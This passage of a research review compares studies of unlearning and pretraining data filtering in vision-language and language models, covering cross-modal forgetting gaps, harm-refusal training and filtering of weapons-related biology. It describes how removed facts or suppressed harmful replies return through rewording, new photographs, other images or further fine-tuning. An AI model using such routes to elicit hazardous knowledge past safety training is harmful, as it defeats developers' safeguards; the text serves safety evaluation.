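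Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.1% of the questions about the 250 subjects correctly in writing and 82.6% from pictures. Because these starting points differ, Liu, Chen and colleagues compare proportional losses, or baseline-normalised reductions:

reduction = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Full-parameter NPO with text-only passages lowered written accuracy from 85.1% to 49.8%, a relative reduction of 41.5% (35.3/85.1). Accuracy from pictures fell only from 82.6% to 71.0%, a relative reduction of 14.0% (11.6/82.6). The difference between the two reductions, 27.4 percentage points, is the penalty for testing with the other kind of input. A developer who saw only the written result would think the removal was about three times as effective as it was for someone with a photograph.

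In the reverse direction, full NPO with pictures cut accuracy on picture questions to 45.2% (a 45.3% reduction) and on written questions to 62.9% (a 26.1% reduction), for a penalty of 19.2 points. More of the effect carried over to text than had carried over to pictures. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe unlearning with pictures as remaining effective in text, which somewhat overstates the result, because the model still answered well over half of the written questions correctly.

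The same pattern appears for every method. The table gives the reductions for Qwen3-VL-8B, worked out from the published accuracies.

| Method | Text unlearning, text test (%) | Text unlearning, picture test (%) | Picture unlearning, picture test (%) | Picture unlearning, text test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, full | 35.3 | 10.2 | 36.6 | 21.5 |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 21.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
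| DPO, full | 30.8 | 8.2 | 32.2 | 19.6 |
| DPO, LoRA | 19.5 | 3.6 | 18.8 | 12.3 |
| NPO, full | 41.5 | 14.0 | 45.3 | 26.1 |
| NPO, LoRA | 27.1 | 8.7 | 29.3 | 18.7 |
| Refusal tuning, full | 37.8 | 12.1 | 40.9 | 24.4 |
| Refusal tuning, LoRA | 25.0 | 7.0 | 26.8 | 16.8 |
| Average | 29.8 | 8.5 | 31.3 | 19.1 |

Full NPO has the largest penalty in both directions. Across the eight rows, the penalty averages 21.2 points from text to pictures and 12.2 points from pictures to text. Between 19% and 34% of the effect of text-only unlearning carried over to pictures, compared with 58% to 66% in the other direction. With 11,906 test questions, sampling error on each score is probably around half a point. It could be somewhat larger because the questions cluster on only 250 subjects, but not enough to change the main result.

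Even the small reductions in the second column may overstate the transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested 500 related subjects that the model was supposed to remember. After text-only unlearning, accuracy from pictures fell by an average of 10.0% for these subjects and 8.5% for the subjects the model was supposed to forget. Without gradient ascent, the bluntest method, the averages were 8.1% and 9.0%. In written tests of the same models the removal was clearly selective, with accuracy falling by 13.4% for the retained subjects and 29.8% for the forgotten ones. Much of the apparent forgetting in the picture tests could therefore be general damage to the model. Some of it may also be spill-over, since the team chose the retained subjects because they were closely related to the forgotten ones.

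In one published example, after full NPO on text passages, Qwen3-VL-8B replied to a written question about Taylor Swift's birthplace that it did not know the exact location. When shown her photograph, it answered "West Reading". The researchers chose this example themselves. After full refusal tuning instead, the same model said it did not know in both cases.

### Why the direction might matter

The recall experiments with unaltered models suggested that a removal should carry over best in models that process names and pictures in similar ways, and worst in older LLaVA-style models. UNLINK-VL gives little support for the first prediction. Qwen3-VL-8B recalled these facts almost as well from pictures as from names, partly because the subjects were chosen to be recognisable in both forms, yet text-only unlearning still carried over poorly. So a developer cannot infer from equal recall before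 unlearning that a removal will work equally well for both inputs. The experiment included no LLaVA model, so it does not show whether those do even worse.

The two-hop account of Venhoff and colleagues could explain the asymmetry. Training on text may suppress a fact mainly in the early processing of its subject's name, which a photograph bypasses. When the training passage instead refers to "the person in the picture", there is no name to act on, so training must change how the model recognises the person or how it retrieves facts later on. Written questions probably share that later retrieval. This is conjecture, because Liu, Chen and colleagues measured only the models' answers, not their internal processing.

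The gap remained in a larger model. With LoRA, Qwen3-VL-32B showed penalties of 14.0 to 16.2 points from text to pictures and 6.3 to 10.3 points from pictures to text, close to the LoRA results for the smaller model. It also forgot slightly less. The team also trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B because it connects vision to language differently, but based its main analysis on the two Qwen models.

### Rewording the question, or going one step further

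The removal was incomplete even when the test used the same kind of input as the training. After full text-only NPO, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered half of the direct written questions, a relative reduction of 41.5%. When GPT-4o reworded the questions, the model answered 55.6%, down from 82.0% before unlearning, a relative reduction of only 32.2%.

The model recalled still more when asked two-step questions. An example would be "On which continent is the country that contains the Perito Moreno Glacier?", which a model can answer by linking the glacier to Argentina and Argentina to South America. Unlearning lowered accuracy on such written questions only from 69.7% to 53.1%. The model had done worse on these questions than on direct ones before unlearning, but it did better on them afterwards.

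That is suggestive, but a correct answer to a two-step question does not prove that the model recalled the middle step. It may have learned directly that the glacier is in South America, without using the fact that it is in Argentina, and continents are easy to guess. The reworded questions are better evidence because they test exactly the same fact. Across all methods and combinations of input, accuracy after unlearning ranged from 53.8% to 77.0% on reworded questions and from 50.7% to 65.2% on two-step questions.

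Full-parameter training removed more knowledge than LoRA in every comparison, but accuracy on related subjects that the model should have kept was 5.3 to 9.1 points lower than with LoRA. Among the methods, NPO removed the most knowledge and DPO preserved the most, with refusal tuning in between. LoRA left general ability mostly intact, with the largest losses in science and mathematics. Gradient ascent lowered the score on ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions, from 74.3% to 68.5%, although the removed facts were about celebrities, landmarks and the like. A developer removing real biology would have to watch for similar damage in subjects much closer to the removed knowledge.

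### Earlier benchmarks with invented people

UNLINK-VL can only use facts that a model already knows. Earlier teams taught a model facts about invented people and then removed some of those facts. This gives researchers more control, because they know exactly what the model learned and from which documents, and they can train a comparison model that never saw the facts. However, a model may store facts learned in a brief final round of training differently from facts repeated across the web.

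Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 fictitious profiles with computer-generated portraits for *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*. They trained two models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on the profiles, then tried to make the models forget 5%, 10% or 15% of the people. Half of their 20,754 questions include a picture, and the rest are text only. For LLaVA, they compared gradient ascent on text alone with gradient ascent on pictures and text together.

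On multiple-choice questions, each version worked best on the kind of input it was trained on, as in UNLINK-VL. On free-answer and fill-in-the-blank questions, text-only training lowered scores more, with or without pictures. But the text-only version also gave worse free answers about people it was supposed to remember, and the researchers suspect that the training disrupted the model's ability to follow instructions. The lower scores therefore may not reflect selective forgetting, and they don't clearly contradict the later result. Gradient ascent was generally not very selective in this benchmark. When the team trained LLaVA with pictures and text to forget 5% of the people, its multiple-choice accuracy fell by 14% for those people and by 15% for the rest.

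In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) added 3,770 generated images with captions to 200 invented authors from an existing text-only benchmark. They trained a LLaVA model on all of this material, then removed 20 of the authors from the model using text, images or both. Their forget score combines three measures of how well the model still reproduces the removed material, including in tests with pictures. The score was 0.35 before unlearning. A comparison model trained without the 20 authors scored 0.19, so perfect removal should bring the score close to 0.19.

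Text-only unlearning rarely lowered the score much without badly damaging the model. DPO, refusal tuning and several other methods left the score between 0.37 and 0.42, no better than before unlearning. NPO did best among the methods that kept other knowledge intact, at 0.29. Unlearning with images alone brought the score to 0.23 with DPO and 0.24 with NPO. These results are consistent with UNLINK-VL's conclusion that unlearning with text is a poor way to remove what a model can recall from images.

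CLEAR also reports that removing facts with text and images together works better than using either alone, but its breakdown only partly supports this. DPO scored worse with both (0.28) than with images alone, and NPO with both also destroyed knowledge the model was meant to keep. The results need some caution because gradient difference with both inputs wipes out that knowledge in the overall comparison but leaves it intact in the breakdown. A later paper, *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), found MLLMU-Bench more stable and treated its own CLEAR results as supplementary.

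*UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the mismatch between inputs directly. It pairs text and picture questions about 500 fictitious and 153 real people, and scores how consistently a model forgets a fact across the two. Text unlearning worked best on text questions and picture unlearning on picture questions, while a mixture of the two improved both. This agrees with the multiple-choice results in MLLMU-Bench and all the results in UNLINK-VL. UMU-Bench's experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old and small model by current standards, but UNLINK-VL finds the same mismatch in Qwen3-VL with facts that researchers had not trained into the model for the test.

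### When removal from pictures leaves the words intact

UNLINK-VL found that the effects of training on pictures carry over better, but other results show that they can fail to carry over at all.

*PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests the removal of facts about 500 real public figures. Like UNLINK-VL, it relies on what the models learned in ordinary training, and one of its two models is the same Qwen3-VL-8B. It defines the removal task over pictures paired with questions, then tests the models with and without the picture. In the Complete Unlearning setting, a model must forget all facts about up to 30% of the people and retain those about the rest.

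After unlearning with gradient difference, Qwen3-VL-8B's multiple-choice accuracy on the people it was trained to forget fell from 60.4% to 14.0% when the questions included their pictures. On text-only versions of the questions, it rose slightly, from 60.0% to 62.3%. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy similarly fell from 62.7% to 10.7% with pictures and stayed at about 63% in text. The models had apparently stopped connecting the faces to the people but kept the biographical facts, so testing only with pictures would have made the removal look excellent.

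Guang and colleagues also ran a version in which the model had to forget only sensitive facts about each person while retaining the ordinary ones. The model still had to recognise each face to answer picture questions about the ordinary facts in the retain set, so it could not succeed by failing to recognise the person. Under this constraint, the removal carried over between text and pictures. With gradient difference, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the sensitive facts now fell by about the same amount in both forms, from 65.3% to 34.8% with pictures and from 60.2% to 31.2% in text.

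This may explain much of the conflict with UNLINK-VL, whose training data covered only the subjects to be forgotten. That training never rewarded the model for keeping other facts while forgetting certain faces, whereas gradient difference did so in PPU-Bench's Complete setting. The explanation is likely but not certain, because the two benchmarks also differ in other ways, including the form of their training examples and their scoring. It also doesn't explain why, with a different method, Gemma-3-12B in the Complete setting lost nearly half of its score on free written answers but hardly any on free answers from pictures.

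Some researchers want a model to forget only what it recognises in images. In *MMUNLEARNER*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) define success as a model that no longer recognises a person's image but keeps its textual knowledge about them. Their method avoids changing the weights that matter most for that knowledge. On MLLMU-Bench, it lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on picture questions about the forgotten people from 55.2% to 44.0%, but lowered text accuracy only from 55.0% to 54.4%. This could be the right goal for a private individual who doesn't want strangers to look them up from a photograph. For hazardous science, the same result would be a failure, because the model would keep the knowledge in text. Readers can't tell from the word "unlearning" in a paper's title which goal its method serves.

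Unlearning trained on pictures can also depend too much on those particular pictures. When Guang and colleagues substituted new photographs of the same people, the models recovered more forgotten information in the Complete setting than under any of their other tests, as one would expect if training had mainly disrupted recognition. In the setting with sensitive facts, rewording the text recovered more than new photographs did from models trained with gradient ascent or gradient difference. UNLINK-VL tests only with new pictures, so its figures for picture unlearning already reflect some of the forgetting lost when the pictures change.

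Results are much more consistent across benchmarks for unlearning with text than for unlearning with pictures. When researchers removed facts using text and tested the model with pictures, the selective effect was usually weak. The one apparent exception, in MLLMU-Bench, looks largely like general damage to the model. When researchers removed facts using pictures, the share of the effect that carried over to text ranged from most to none.

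### From celebrities to hazardous science

All these experiments remove separate facts about people, places or works that the model can easily identify. A scientific topic, by contrast, consists of many related facts and methods, and an image of it may be a graph, a micrograph or an apparatus with no proper name. Listing every way a figure can refer to a topic may also be harder for a developer than collecting photographs of a celebrity. The size of the penalty in UNLINK-VL is therefore not an estimate of what would happen with biology or chemistry.

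None of the benchmarks discussed so far combines images with proxy questions for hazardous science like those in WMDP. The eight multimodal unlearning benchmarks that Guang and colleagues compare cover concepts, identities, private data, events and rumours about football transfers. The overview in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) adds one on links between invented people and their attributes. Other unlearning studies pair images with harmful requests, but they score whether the reply is harmful, not whether the model can still recall a particular fact.

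The studies also use different removal methods. To unlearn hazardous knowledge on WMDP, Li and colleagues used representation misdirection, which scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text and holds them steady on other text. UNLINK-VL does not include this method. Dontsov and colleagues tried it with text alone, and the forget score dropped to 0.02, but the score for retained knowledge also dropped, to 0.01, so the model had lost nearly everything. It is unknown whether forgetting would carry over to images if the method worked as well as it did on WMDP.

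In UNLINK-VL, even the most effective combination left the model answering 45.2% of the questions it should have forgotten. Full NPO, which removed the most, also had the largest share of its effect carry over from text to pictures, so a stronger removal might carry over more fully. But that share was only a third, and accuracy from pictures fell just as much on facts the model should have kept. The models in these experiments were small or mid-sized, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the larger systems people use have never been publicly tested this way.

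The order of unlearning and vision training could also matter. Each team removed facts from a model that could already process images. A developer might instead unlearn hazardous text in a language model and add vision afterwards, so that the knowledge is removed before the model can link images to it. The later training could also restore some of that knowledge. None of the four combinations in UNLINK-VL covers this case.

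## Experiments on suppressing harmful answers, and why they point the other way

Another group of experiments, in which researchers trained models to stop answering harmful requests, came close to the opposite conclusion. After training on text alone, the models also mostly stopped answering harmful requests that came with images. The most likely reason for the conflict is that these models had to learn to decline a broad kind of request, whereas the earlier experiments tried to remove particular facts from models.

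### The argument that text is enough

In adapter models, the language model writes every reply, whether or not the request includes a picture. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that if training stops the language model from writing harmful replies, the form of the request should matter little. Developers could then avoid collecting harmful images, a slow job they would have to repeat for audio, video and every other new kind of input.

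The experiments tested the idea on two LLaVA models, changing only the language model in each. The training objective combined gradient ascent on harmful replies, training towards a fixed refusal, and a term that kept answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's. Llama Guard, a classifier, then labelled the replies safe or unsafe. On two collections of harmful requests with images, it flagged 75.7% and 37.5% of the original LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies as unsafe. After text-only unlearning, it flagged 7.5% and 1.8%. After unlearning on images with text, it flagged 28.5% and 21.0%, and the training took 14.7 hours of computing instead of 2.2.

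Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that images add nothing to the training. Their own results make this doubtful, because the image set they used for unlearning was small and narrow, and they concede that its poor coverage probably explains the weaker result. When they trained LLaVA-1.5 on refusals with a much more varied image set, Llama Guard flagged 7.9% of its answers on the first collection, about the same as after text-only unlearning. They did not try unlearning on the varied set. Their results therefore show only that unlearning with varied text worked better than unlearning with narrow images.

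The structural argument has a gap too. In UNLINK-VL every picture also passed through the language model, and text-only removal still carried over poorly.

### Three architectures, trained in both directions

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) kept the same objective and again changed only the language model. They used three models that connect vision to language in different ways. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses a small two-layer network, InstructBLIP-7B compresses each image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS-9B has cross-attention layers. The team trained one version of each model on 1,500 written examples and tested it with 500 images. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training another version on 1,500 examples with images and testing it with 72 written requests.

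They scored each reply in two ways. String matching counts a reply as harmful if it contains none of 28 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". Llama Guard 4, a later version of the classifier, scores the reply based on its content.

| Model | Training → test | No refusal phrase, before (%) | No refusal phrase, after (%) | Judged unsafe, before (%) | Judged unsafe, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
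| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text → images | 85.6 | 0.9 | 33.8 | 0.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Text → images | 96.6 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| IDEFICS-9B | Text → images | 92.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Images → text | 73.6 | 40.3 | 36.1 | 13.9 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Images → text | 95.2 | 3.1 | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| IDEFICS-9B | Images → text | 100.0 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 9.7 |

After text training, fewer than 5% of the replies to images counted as harmful, whichever scorer was used. LLaVA provides the best evidence that the training reduced harmful replies, since a third of its replies were unsafe beforehand. IDEFICS provides almost none, because Llama Guard 4 classified only 0.3% of its replies as unsafe before training.

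Training with images carried over less well to written requests. LLaVA still gave unsafe replies to 13.9% of them, IDEFICS to 9.7% and InstructBLIP to 2.8%. Balaji and colleagues attribute this order to architecture. InstructBLIP's narrow connector ties pictures closely to words, they argue, while LLaVA's simple one lets the language model process them separately. But there were only 72 requests, so these percentages amount to ten, seven and two replies. When the team repeated nominally the same training in a comparison of which components to train, the figures were 16.7% for LLaVA, 2.8% for InstructBLIP and 1.4% for IDEFICS. LLaVA did worst in both runs, but IDEFICS moved from second to first, so there is little evidence for the architectural explanation.

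This asymmetry is the reverse of the one in UNLINK-VL, where training with pictures carried over better than training on text. It is also less certain, because UNLINK-VL tested the same facts in both forms, whereas Balaji and colleagues used different training examples and requests in each direction. Their written test may have been harder to pass than their image test.

### Two scorers, two sizes of recovery

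In a further test, other images restored part of the suppressed harmful behaviour in all three text-trained models. The amount restored depends heavily on the scorer. It is 58–69% in the paper's introduction but 19.2% in its list of contributions.

The higher range comes from string matching, which counts replies without a refusal phrase. These made up 57.7% of replies from InstructBLIP, 64.4% from IDEFICS and 69.2% from LLaVA. The 19.2% figure is for InstructBLIP alone and is the share of its replies that Llama Guard 4 judged unsafe. The same classifier judged 16.3% of LLaVA's replies and 39.4% of IDEFICS's unsafe.

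Neither figure measures the share of suppressed behaviour that returned, because Balaji and colleagues do not report how the models answered these images before unlearning. The percentages also do not fit the reported 90 images, since no whole number of replies out of 90 comes to 69.2%.

To check the scorers, three annotators read replies without knowing which model had written them. They counted refusals and broken or nonsensical replies as safe. On the 175 replies all three read, string matching caught 72% of those they judged unsafe, but 31% of the replies it flagged were false positives. Only 10% of the replies Llama Guard 4 flagged were false positives, but it caught just 51% of the unsafe ones. Among replies from models after unlearning, it caught only 26% of the unsafe ones.

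The errors have different causes. After unlearning, LLaVA often repeated the question or kept saying that it did not know. These replies are useless, but string matching counts them as harmful if they contain none of its refusal phrases. Its list also includes single words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", so it can count a harmful reply with a warning attached as a refusal. Llama Guard 4 tends to miss replies that comply only in part. Chakraborty and colleagues found that an earlier version also raised false alarms, sometimes flagging a reply that described a harmful image without doing what the user asked.

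These errors barely affect the results for text-trained models on the main image test, because both scorers give figures near zero. For LLaVA after training with images, the true rate is probably between 13.9% and 40.3%. The disagreement matters most for the remedy that Balaji and colleagues propose, which trains only the parts of the language model with the most influence across the two kinds of input. Measured by Llama Guard 4, the remedy cut LLaVA's rate of unsafe replies to written requests from 13.9% to 1.4%, but measured by string matching, the rate rose from 40.3% to 43.1%. Broken replies may well account for the rise, as the team argues, but a classifier that misses three quarters of the unsafe replies after unlearning is too unreliable to confirm it.

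### Mixing text and images

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, asked whether each training example should keep its image. They took a public set of safe and unsafe requests with images and made a text version of each by replacing the image with a caption. They then used NPO to suppress the unsafe replies, with the safe requests as the retain set.

Their method, ModRoute, chooses which examples to convert. It measures how strongly an example's loss depends on its picture:

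G = (1/n) · Σ |∂loss/∂vₖ|

Here v₁ to vₙ are the picture's pixel values. A large G means small changes to the pixels would change the loss a lot, so training on that example would strongly affect how the model handles images. ModRoute converts the examples with the largest G to text and leaves the others unchanged. It recalculates G during training.

The team summed up the results in one score:

score = 0.6 · U + 0.2 · S + 0.2 · (1 − R)

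U is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses or answers irrelevantly, and R is the same share for safe requests. S is the share of replies to safe requests that match a reference answer. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with ModRoute converting half the examples.

| Training examples | U (%) | S (%) | R (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7 | 66.3 | 10.6 | 0.484 |
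| Images with text only | 46.0 | 57.5 | 33.5 | 0.524 |
| Text only | 46.3 | 68.2 | 19.4 | 0.575 |
| Selective mixture | 97.6 | 61.2 | 30.5 | 0.847 |

The score makes the weaker methods look better than they are. A model that refused everything would get 0.6, more than either kind of training achieved on its own. After training on images with text, another model, InternVL3-8B, rejected nearly all requests, including safe ones, and scored 0.598.

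In the table, text-only training suppresses no more unsafe replies than training with images does. It scores higher because it does less damage to safe replies. In other runs, with 341 examples of each kind, text-only training did suppress more, at 47.6% against 32.6%.

The selective mixture's advantage looks real, although 0.847 came from an above-average run. Over five runs with different random seeds, the mixture averaged 0.814, while converting a random half of the examples averaged 0.563. The mixture also made LLaVA refuse or give irrelevant answers to 30.5% of safe requests, up from 10.6%, a drawback that the score only partly reflects.

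### Testing the explanations for the conflict

A model can pass these harm tests by refusing or by writing nonsense, so it may pass while still having the hazardous knowledge. Refusals account for most of the success that Balaji and colleagues found on images. After text training, at least 95.6% of each model's replies contained a refusal phrase, which the training had rewarded.

But this scoring rule alone cannot explain the conflict, because a refusal also lowers accuracy in UNLINK-VL and so counts as forgetting. When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse written questions about their subjects, its accuracy fell about three times as far on questions with names as on questions with pictures. If learned refusals always carried over to images, the two drops would have been similar.

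The more important difference seems to be what triggers the refusal. Harmful requests form a broad category, and a model can detect signs of harm in words or in a picture. The subjects in UNLINK-VL share no such feature. Nothing in a photograph of Taylor Swift marks her as someone the model should forget, and the model should still answer questions about other singers. A refusal learned for her name can apply to her photograph only if the model connects the two early enough to trigger the refusal.

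Text-only results support this explanation. In Balaji and colleagues' experiment, the share of LLaVA's replies that contained no refusal phrase fell from 58.0% to 2.0% on new written requests. In UNLINK-VL, rewording a question brought back some of the removed facts. Even without images, therefore, the refusals generalised much further than the forgetting did.

A broad category may not be enough without explicit training to refuse. Yao and colleagues used NPO, which does not train the model to refuse, and after text-only training LLaVA still gave relevant answers to more than half of the unsafe requests. But their data, learning rate and length of training also differed from those of Balaji and colleagues. Nobody has yet varied the category and the refusal target separately.

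One of Yao and colleagues' tests is closer to the work on facts. They trained LLaVA on invented people whom it had to identify by their faces, then tried to make it forget some of them. Its recall score for those people fell from 0.90 to 0.65 after text-only unlearning and to 0.68 after unlearning with images and text. So the near-total suppression disappears when the test measures recall of facts. Text-only unlearning also worked about as well as unlearning with images and text, which is unexpected given the UNLINK-VL results. This is possibly because Yao and colleagues' method replaces the picture with a description, whereas the written passages in UNLINK-VL name the subject. Training on a description may affect the same later steps of recall that the model uses for a photograph.

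The age of the models explains less, because LLaVA started with many unsafe replies and lost nearly all of them. Balaji and colleagues did test old models, and Ashok and colleagues found that InstructBLIP and LLaVA recall much less from images even before unlearning. A model that understands little of an image will often give a harmless reply, which may be why IDEFICS gave so few unsafe replies to begin with.

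The pattern also held when Yao and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which is from the same family as the main model in UNLINK-VL. After text-only training, it refused or gave irrelevant answers to 89.9% of unsafe requests, compared with 65.1% after training on images with text. They do not report how often the original Qwen3-VL-4B refused, so some of the 89.9% may come from its earlier safety training, but text-only training still produced the higher rate.

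### Suppressed answers and absent knowledge

Knowledge is absent from a model if no input can elicit it, whereas a suppressed answer could still appear under other conditions. Either could produce a harmless reply or a low accuracy score. Yao and colleagues had LLaVA sort internet memes into three levels of harmfulness. After training on one mixture of examples, it correctly classified only 0.7% of the memes it was supposed to forget, while random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The model had most likely learned to avoid the correct label, which it could do only if it could still tell which label was correct.

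Balaji and colleagues looked for suppression inside their models. They compared the activations of the original and the altered model on the same inputs, using a measure called centred kernel alignment:

similarity = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X holds the original model's activations at one layer, and Y holds the altered model's, with one row per input. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. A similarity of 1 means unlearning has left the model's representation of those inputs essentially unchanged.

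In all three models, the similarity stayed close to 1 through the early and middle layers and fell only in the last ones. For LLaVA after text training, it was still 0.95 on harmful images, even though the share of replies without a refusal phrase had dropped from 86% to 1%. Balaji and colleagues infer that the training changed a decision made near the output and left the underlying knowledge in place. That is plausible, and the partial recovery with other images supports it. But the similarity measures how the model represents a request, and is weak evidence of whether it stores the facts needed to answer. Linear probes like those Li and colleagues used with WMDP would test that more directly.

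The recovered replies have a similar limitation. Llama Guard 4 and the annotators judged whether a reply was harmful, but nobody checked whether its technical content was correct, so confident but useless instructions count as unsafe. The recovery therefore shows that the models could be made to comply again, but not that they had kept accurate knowledge.

Proxy questions could show whether a model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge. Suppose again that growing alum crystals were dangerous, and that a developer trained a model to refuse requests for the recipe. The model might also refuse when a user sends a photograph of the crystals, and both scorers would record a success. A question about how the solubility of the substance in the photograph changes with temperature does not look harmful, so the model would have less reason to refuse it. A correct answer that the model could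 not have guessed would show that it still has part of the knowledge. None of these three teams asked such questions.

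## Removing hazardous documents before training, and the figures inside them

Unlearning tries to remove a fact that a model already knows, and in UNLINK-VL the model could often still recall the fact from a photograph after text-only unlearning. Data filtering avoids this problem when it works, because a model that never learned a fact can't recall it from a name or a picture. But the developer has to remove every source of the fact, and the filters that researchers have described in most detail check only text, so a model that also trains on images could still learn the fact from them.

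### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues screened about 410 million web documents for biology that could bear on weapons. To decide what to remove, they used 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's creators had collected on the benchmark's subjects.

The first stage is a keyword list. The team had a language model pick out specialised terms from about 15,000 of the papers and dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, passed without further checks. On labelled test documents, the list flagged 98% of those on the target subjects, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were about those subjects.

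The second stage is a small classifier that reads the flagged documents in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is hazardous. The team removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. In the last phase of training, this removed 5.0% of the documents, whereas a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.0% in a version that also used the classifier earlier in training. The classifier's labelled examples were all text. Almost all the hazardous ones were scientific papers, so the team had another model rewrite them as lecture transcripts, exams and articles to make the classifier more general.

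The filter was deliberately too broad. It removed documents such as an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

The team then trained three 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science. One model had no filtering. The "strong" filter used only the keyword list in both phases and removed 8.4% of documents in the first and 9.4% in the second. The "weak" filter was identical in the first phase, but in the second it added the classifier, which kept about half of the flagged documents. All three models trained on the same number of tokens.

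The table shows their scores on general tests and on the two repaired versions of WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. MMLU, one of the general tests, covers 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP, options listed (%) | WMDP, options hidden (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
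| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Both filtered models score at about chance when the answer options are hidden, but nine or ten points above chance when the options are listed. The team's summary that filtering brings the score close to chance therefore fits only the version with hidden options. The remaining points could come from leftover knowledge or from eliminating wrong options, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

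Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not explain the gap in scores between the unfiltered and weakly filtered models. Filtered models may have seen fewer multiple-choice biology questions, which could have lowered their scores, so O'Brien and colleagues trained both models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing those with blocked terms. Both models gained about two points.

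### Resistance to further training

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tested how quickly the missing knowledge came back. They trained each model on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They report that all the models improved, but the filtered ones were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. They had protected one model by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when a hazardous topic comes up. That model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training.

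Training on ordinary encyclopedia text also undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. This is good evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge, since unrelated training apparently had nothing to uncover.

The resistance has limits. The 300 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power.

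### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a smaller effect from a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored training documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those that scored above a threshold, and trained pairs of models with and without the removed documents. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%.

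The team describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model thus lost 33% of the original's advantage over guessing. Without the correction for guessing, the drop is 2.9 points, or 8.6% of the original score. Chen and colleagues give both accuracies as ±0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the 33% is uncertain by five or six percentage points in either direction.

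The correction is reasonable, but it makes a small change look large when the model's initial score is close to chance. Anthropic's model recalled about 12% of the answers before filtering and 8% after, according to the guessing formula used earlier for Zephyr-7B. The experiment therefore measures how much filtering reduced this knowledge in a model that had little of it to begin with.

When measured the same way, the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures. On the full set of public biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter lowered their model's score from 52.8% to 41.2%. That drop of 11.6 points cut the model's margin above guessing by only 42%. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Chen and colleagues may have used a different mix of WMDP questions.

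Chen and colleagues also compared several ways of detecting harmful documents, but the results on test documents did not carry over well to real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on documents the team had generated, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of harmful documents found with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when Claude rechecked the documents the smaller model had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained without filtering. The team suspects that real training documents differ too much from the generated ones. They used the smaller model alone for the final filter.

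### How much useful science a filter removes

If a filter removes only documents about weapons, a model may still learn much of the same material from ordinary biology and chemistry, but a broader filter removes more of that science too. Chen and colleagues could adjust how much their filter removed by moving its threshold. At the setting they chose, they found no significant loss on tests of harmless tasks. More aggressive filtering mainly lowered scores on the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU.

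O'Brien and colleagues got a larger effect with less loss of general knowledge. The strong filter lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weak filter barely changed it, perhaps partly because the team replaced the documents it removed with other science. But their unfiltered model scored only 45% on MMLU, so it probably had little expert science to lose. A filter that does little harm to a model at this level might still remove knowledge that a virologist would want from a stronger one.

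There is little evidence from larger models. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, a report in The Indian Express, describes how the Chinese company Moonshot recently removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, while trying to preserve ordinary coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and hacking may be harder to separate from programming than weapons biology is from the rest of biology.

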